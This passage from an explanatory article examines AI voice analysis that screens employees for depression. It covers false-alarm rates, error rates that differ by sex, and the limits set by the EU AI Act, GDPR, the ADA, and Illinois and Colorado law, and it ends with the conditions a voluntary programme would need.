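Continuous monitoring makes false alarms harder to avoid. If the software assessed everyone once a month and its mistakes were independent from month to month, it would falsely flag more than 97% of healthy employees at least once within a year. But its mistakes would probably repeat, because a person's usual pitch and loudness change little. The software would then flag mostly the same 252 people every month, and a manager might take the repetition as confirmation that the flags were correct.

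The burden of false alarms also depends on how specificity differs between groups. Suppose an employer has 500 women and 500 men, 5% of each group are depressed, and the model has the error rates Kintsugi published for each sex. It would wrongly flag about 148 of the 475 healthy women and 76 of the 475 healthy men, so women would receive about two thirds of the false alarms. In groups of this size, each percentage-point drop in specificity would add about five false alarms.

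The model would still be more likely to miss depression in men than in women. This harms men in a clinic, but at work it might protect their jobs. A developer who lowered the threshold for men, to give them the same chance of detection as women, would help male patients but reveal more male employees' depression to their employers.

A common check for discrimination in hiring could miss this gap. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a test is suspect if one group passes it less than 80% as often as another. Here about 67% of women and 82% of men would avoid a flag, a ratio of 0.82, so the test would not be suspect under this rule despite the difference in false alarms.

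### Is depression an emotion under European law?

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The EU introduced the ban partly because the link between expressions and feelings is weak.

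*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets the ban. The ban protects job candidates and people on probation as well as established staff. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but it may track its customers' anger. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which the guidelines take to include faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm, but not the content of written text. An employer who scored only the transcript of an interview might therefore fall outside the ban.

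It is less clear whether the ban covers depression. The Act counts sadness as an emotion but not physical states such as pain and fatigue, and the Commission adds that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. A company could argue that depression is an illness, so a system that detects it doesn't infer an emotion. The PHQ-8 gives this argument some support, because a person can reach the cut-off without reporting low mood.

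The Commission nevertheless says that the medical exception does not cover systems intended to detect burnout or depression at work, and that these systems remain prohibited. An exception is only needed for something the ban would otherwise cover, so the Commission must regard these systems as inferring emotions. It also wants "emotion" to be read broadly and the exception narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could take a different view. Still, an employer in the EU who used voices or faces to look for depression would be taking a serious legal risk.

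The medical exception mainly covers therapeutic devices that carry the CE mark, which shows a product meets EU requirements. Even then, an employer has to show that the use is strictly necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. A confidential questionnaire would usually be less intrusive. The safety exception could allow an employer to measure stress in someone who operates dangerous machinery, but not to use the result to judge their performance.

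The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the Act, notes that they rolled back nothing already in force, so the ban on inferring emotions at work still stands. But they delayed the rules for systems that the Act permits but classes as high-risk, including AI used in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Software that scores candidates' words, which the emotion ban may not cover, therefore won't be subject to the high-risk rules until December 2027. The amendments also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could make it easier to compare errors between ethnic groups.

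Data protection law also limits how employers can use these inferences. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to health information, which probably includes an inference that someone is depressed, even if it is wrong. An employer needs a specific legal ground to process such information. Explicit consent is one, but European regulators doubt that employees can consent freely, because refusing might have consequences. Occupational medicine is another, but it requires a professional with a duty of secrecy, so it doesn't cover a dashboard for managers. The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone, with tighter limits if they rely on health data.

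### Medical examinations under American law

The United States has no general ban on inferring emotions at work. The most relevant federal law is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which applies to employers with at least 15 employees and limits medical examinations at each stage of employment.

An employer may not require a medical examination before making a job offer. After an offer, it may require one if everyone entering the same kind of job has to take it. It may require one of a current employee only if the examination is related to the job and necessary for the business. Employers may also offer voluntary examinations as part of a health programme, and must keep the results in separate, confidential files.

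Software sold as a depression detector would almost certainly count as a medical examination, because its purpose is to reveal a mental illness. Using it to choose between applicants would then be unlawful, even if it was accurate and the Food and Drug Administration had reviewed it. A tool that scores personality or energy is harder to classify. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that a personality test was a medical examination because psychologists had designed it partly to reveal mental illness, although the employer said it had used the test only to measure personality traits. By that reasoning, a test's design can matter more than the employer's intention. A tool that picks up depression by accident may fall outside the rule on examinations, but the ADA also restricts selection criteria that tend to screen out people with disabilities.

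The ADA can also protect people who aren't depressed. It covers someone whom an employer wrongly regards as having an impairment, unless the supposed impairment is both minor and short-lived. Some of the 252 healthy employees in the example might therefore have a claim if the employer demoted them because of a flag, but they would have to find out about the flag to bring one.

In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about rules that unintentionally disadvantage a group. That leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits and the states. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination against protected groups. It also requires them to tell workers about AI used in employment decisions. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026) describes rules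 proposed in May on when and how employers must give this notice. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the notice would include how employers use the technology and what kinds of data it considers. An older Illinois law requires notice and an explanation when employers use AI to analyse video interviews.

A 2024 Colorado act would have required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027, as do new Californian rules on automated decisions.

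Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires employers to tell people if software will materially influence a decision about hiring, pay or another important aspect of employment. If the decision goes against someone, the employer has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then correct false personal data and ask for a human to review the decision, where this is "commercially reasonable". But there is no right to correct a prediction or a score, so an employee whom software wrongly marked as depressed could not have that result corrected.

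Human review of a depression score would also be awkward. The reviewer has to consider the available primary evidence and must not simply defer to the software. But the best evidence would be information about the employee's mental health, which the ADA generally bars employers from asking about unless the job requires it.

Enforcement in Colorado will probably be gentle at first. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reports that the attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that this promise isn't binding and asks for at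 least another year to comply. For workers, the promise has a different weakness, because using a tool that picks up depression by accident would rarely be an intentional violation.

### Could a voluntary programme work?

The best argument for using a depression detector at work is that it might reach people who get no help now. An employee who hasn't recognised their own depression, or doesn't want to raise it with a doctor, might try a private one-minute check. If only they see the result, a false alarm causes them some worry and perhaps leads to a questionnaire, but it doesn't affect their chances of promotion.

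For this to work, an outside provider would have to run the programme, and the employer should not learn who took part or who was flagged. Employees should not be rewarded for taking part or penalised for refusing, because even a small discount on health insurance puts pressure on people who need the money. The provider should also delete the recordings. Malo and colleagues report concerns that large stores of voice data are more likely to leak or be sold on. Flagged employees should have access to a clinician and to treatment they can afford, and the provider should publish its error rates by sex, age and ethnicity.

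Employers often ask for group totals instead of individual results, for example to find a department under strain. With software this inaccurate, the totals would be almost useless. If 5% of a department were depressed, the software would flag 29% of its staff. If depression were twice as common, it would flag 31%. In a department of 200, that is a difference of about five people, which could easily be due to chance. The mix of women and men would affect the totals far more. If 5% of each sex were depressed, the software would flag 33% of an all-female department and 18% of an all-male one, because its error rates differ by sex. A manager might conclude that the women were under more strain, even though the two departments were equally healthy.

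Confidentiality also weakens the main reason for using voices, which is that workers may lie on a questionnaire if their employer might see the answers. Workers who trust that nobody at work will see their answers have much less reason to lie, and the PHQ-9 questionnaire takes only a few minutes and is more accurate than current voice models. A voice check might still attract people who would never fill in a form. An employer could test this by randomly offering staff either the voice check or the questionnaire and having the outside provider count how many depressed people in each group begin treatment.

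In the EU, even a well-run voluntary programme may be unlawful, because the Commission considers it prohibited to use emotion recognition to assess employees' wellbeing. It does allow such software for personal training if the results don't reach human resources and can't affect the person's job. It also says the ban doesn't cover doctors who use emotion recognition during an examination. A European employer who wants to help depressed staff would face less legal risk by paying for confidential appointments with an independent doctor, who could decide whether a voice score would add anything to talking with the patient.
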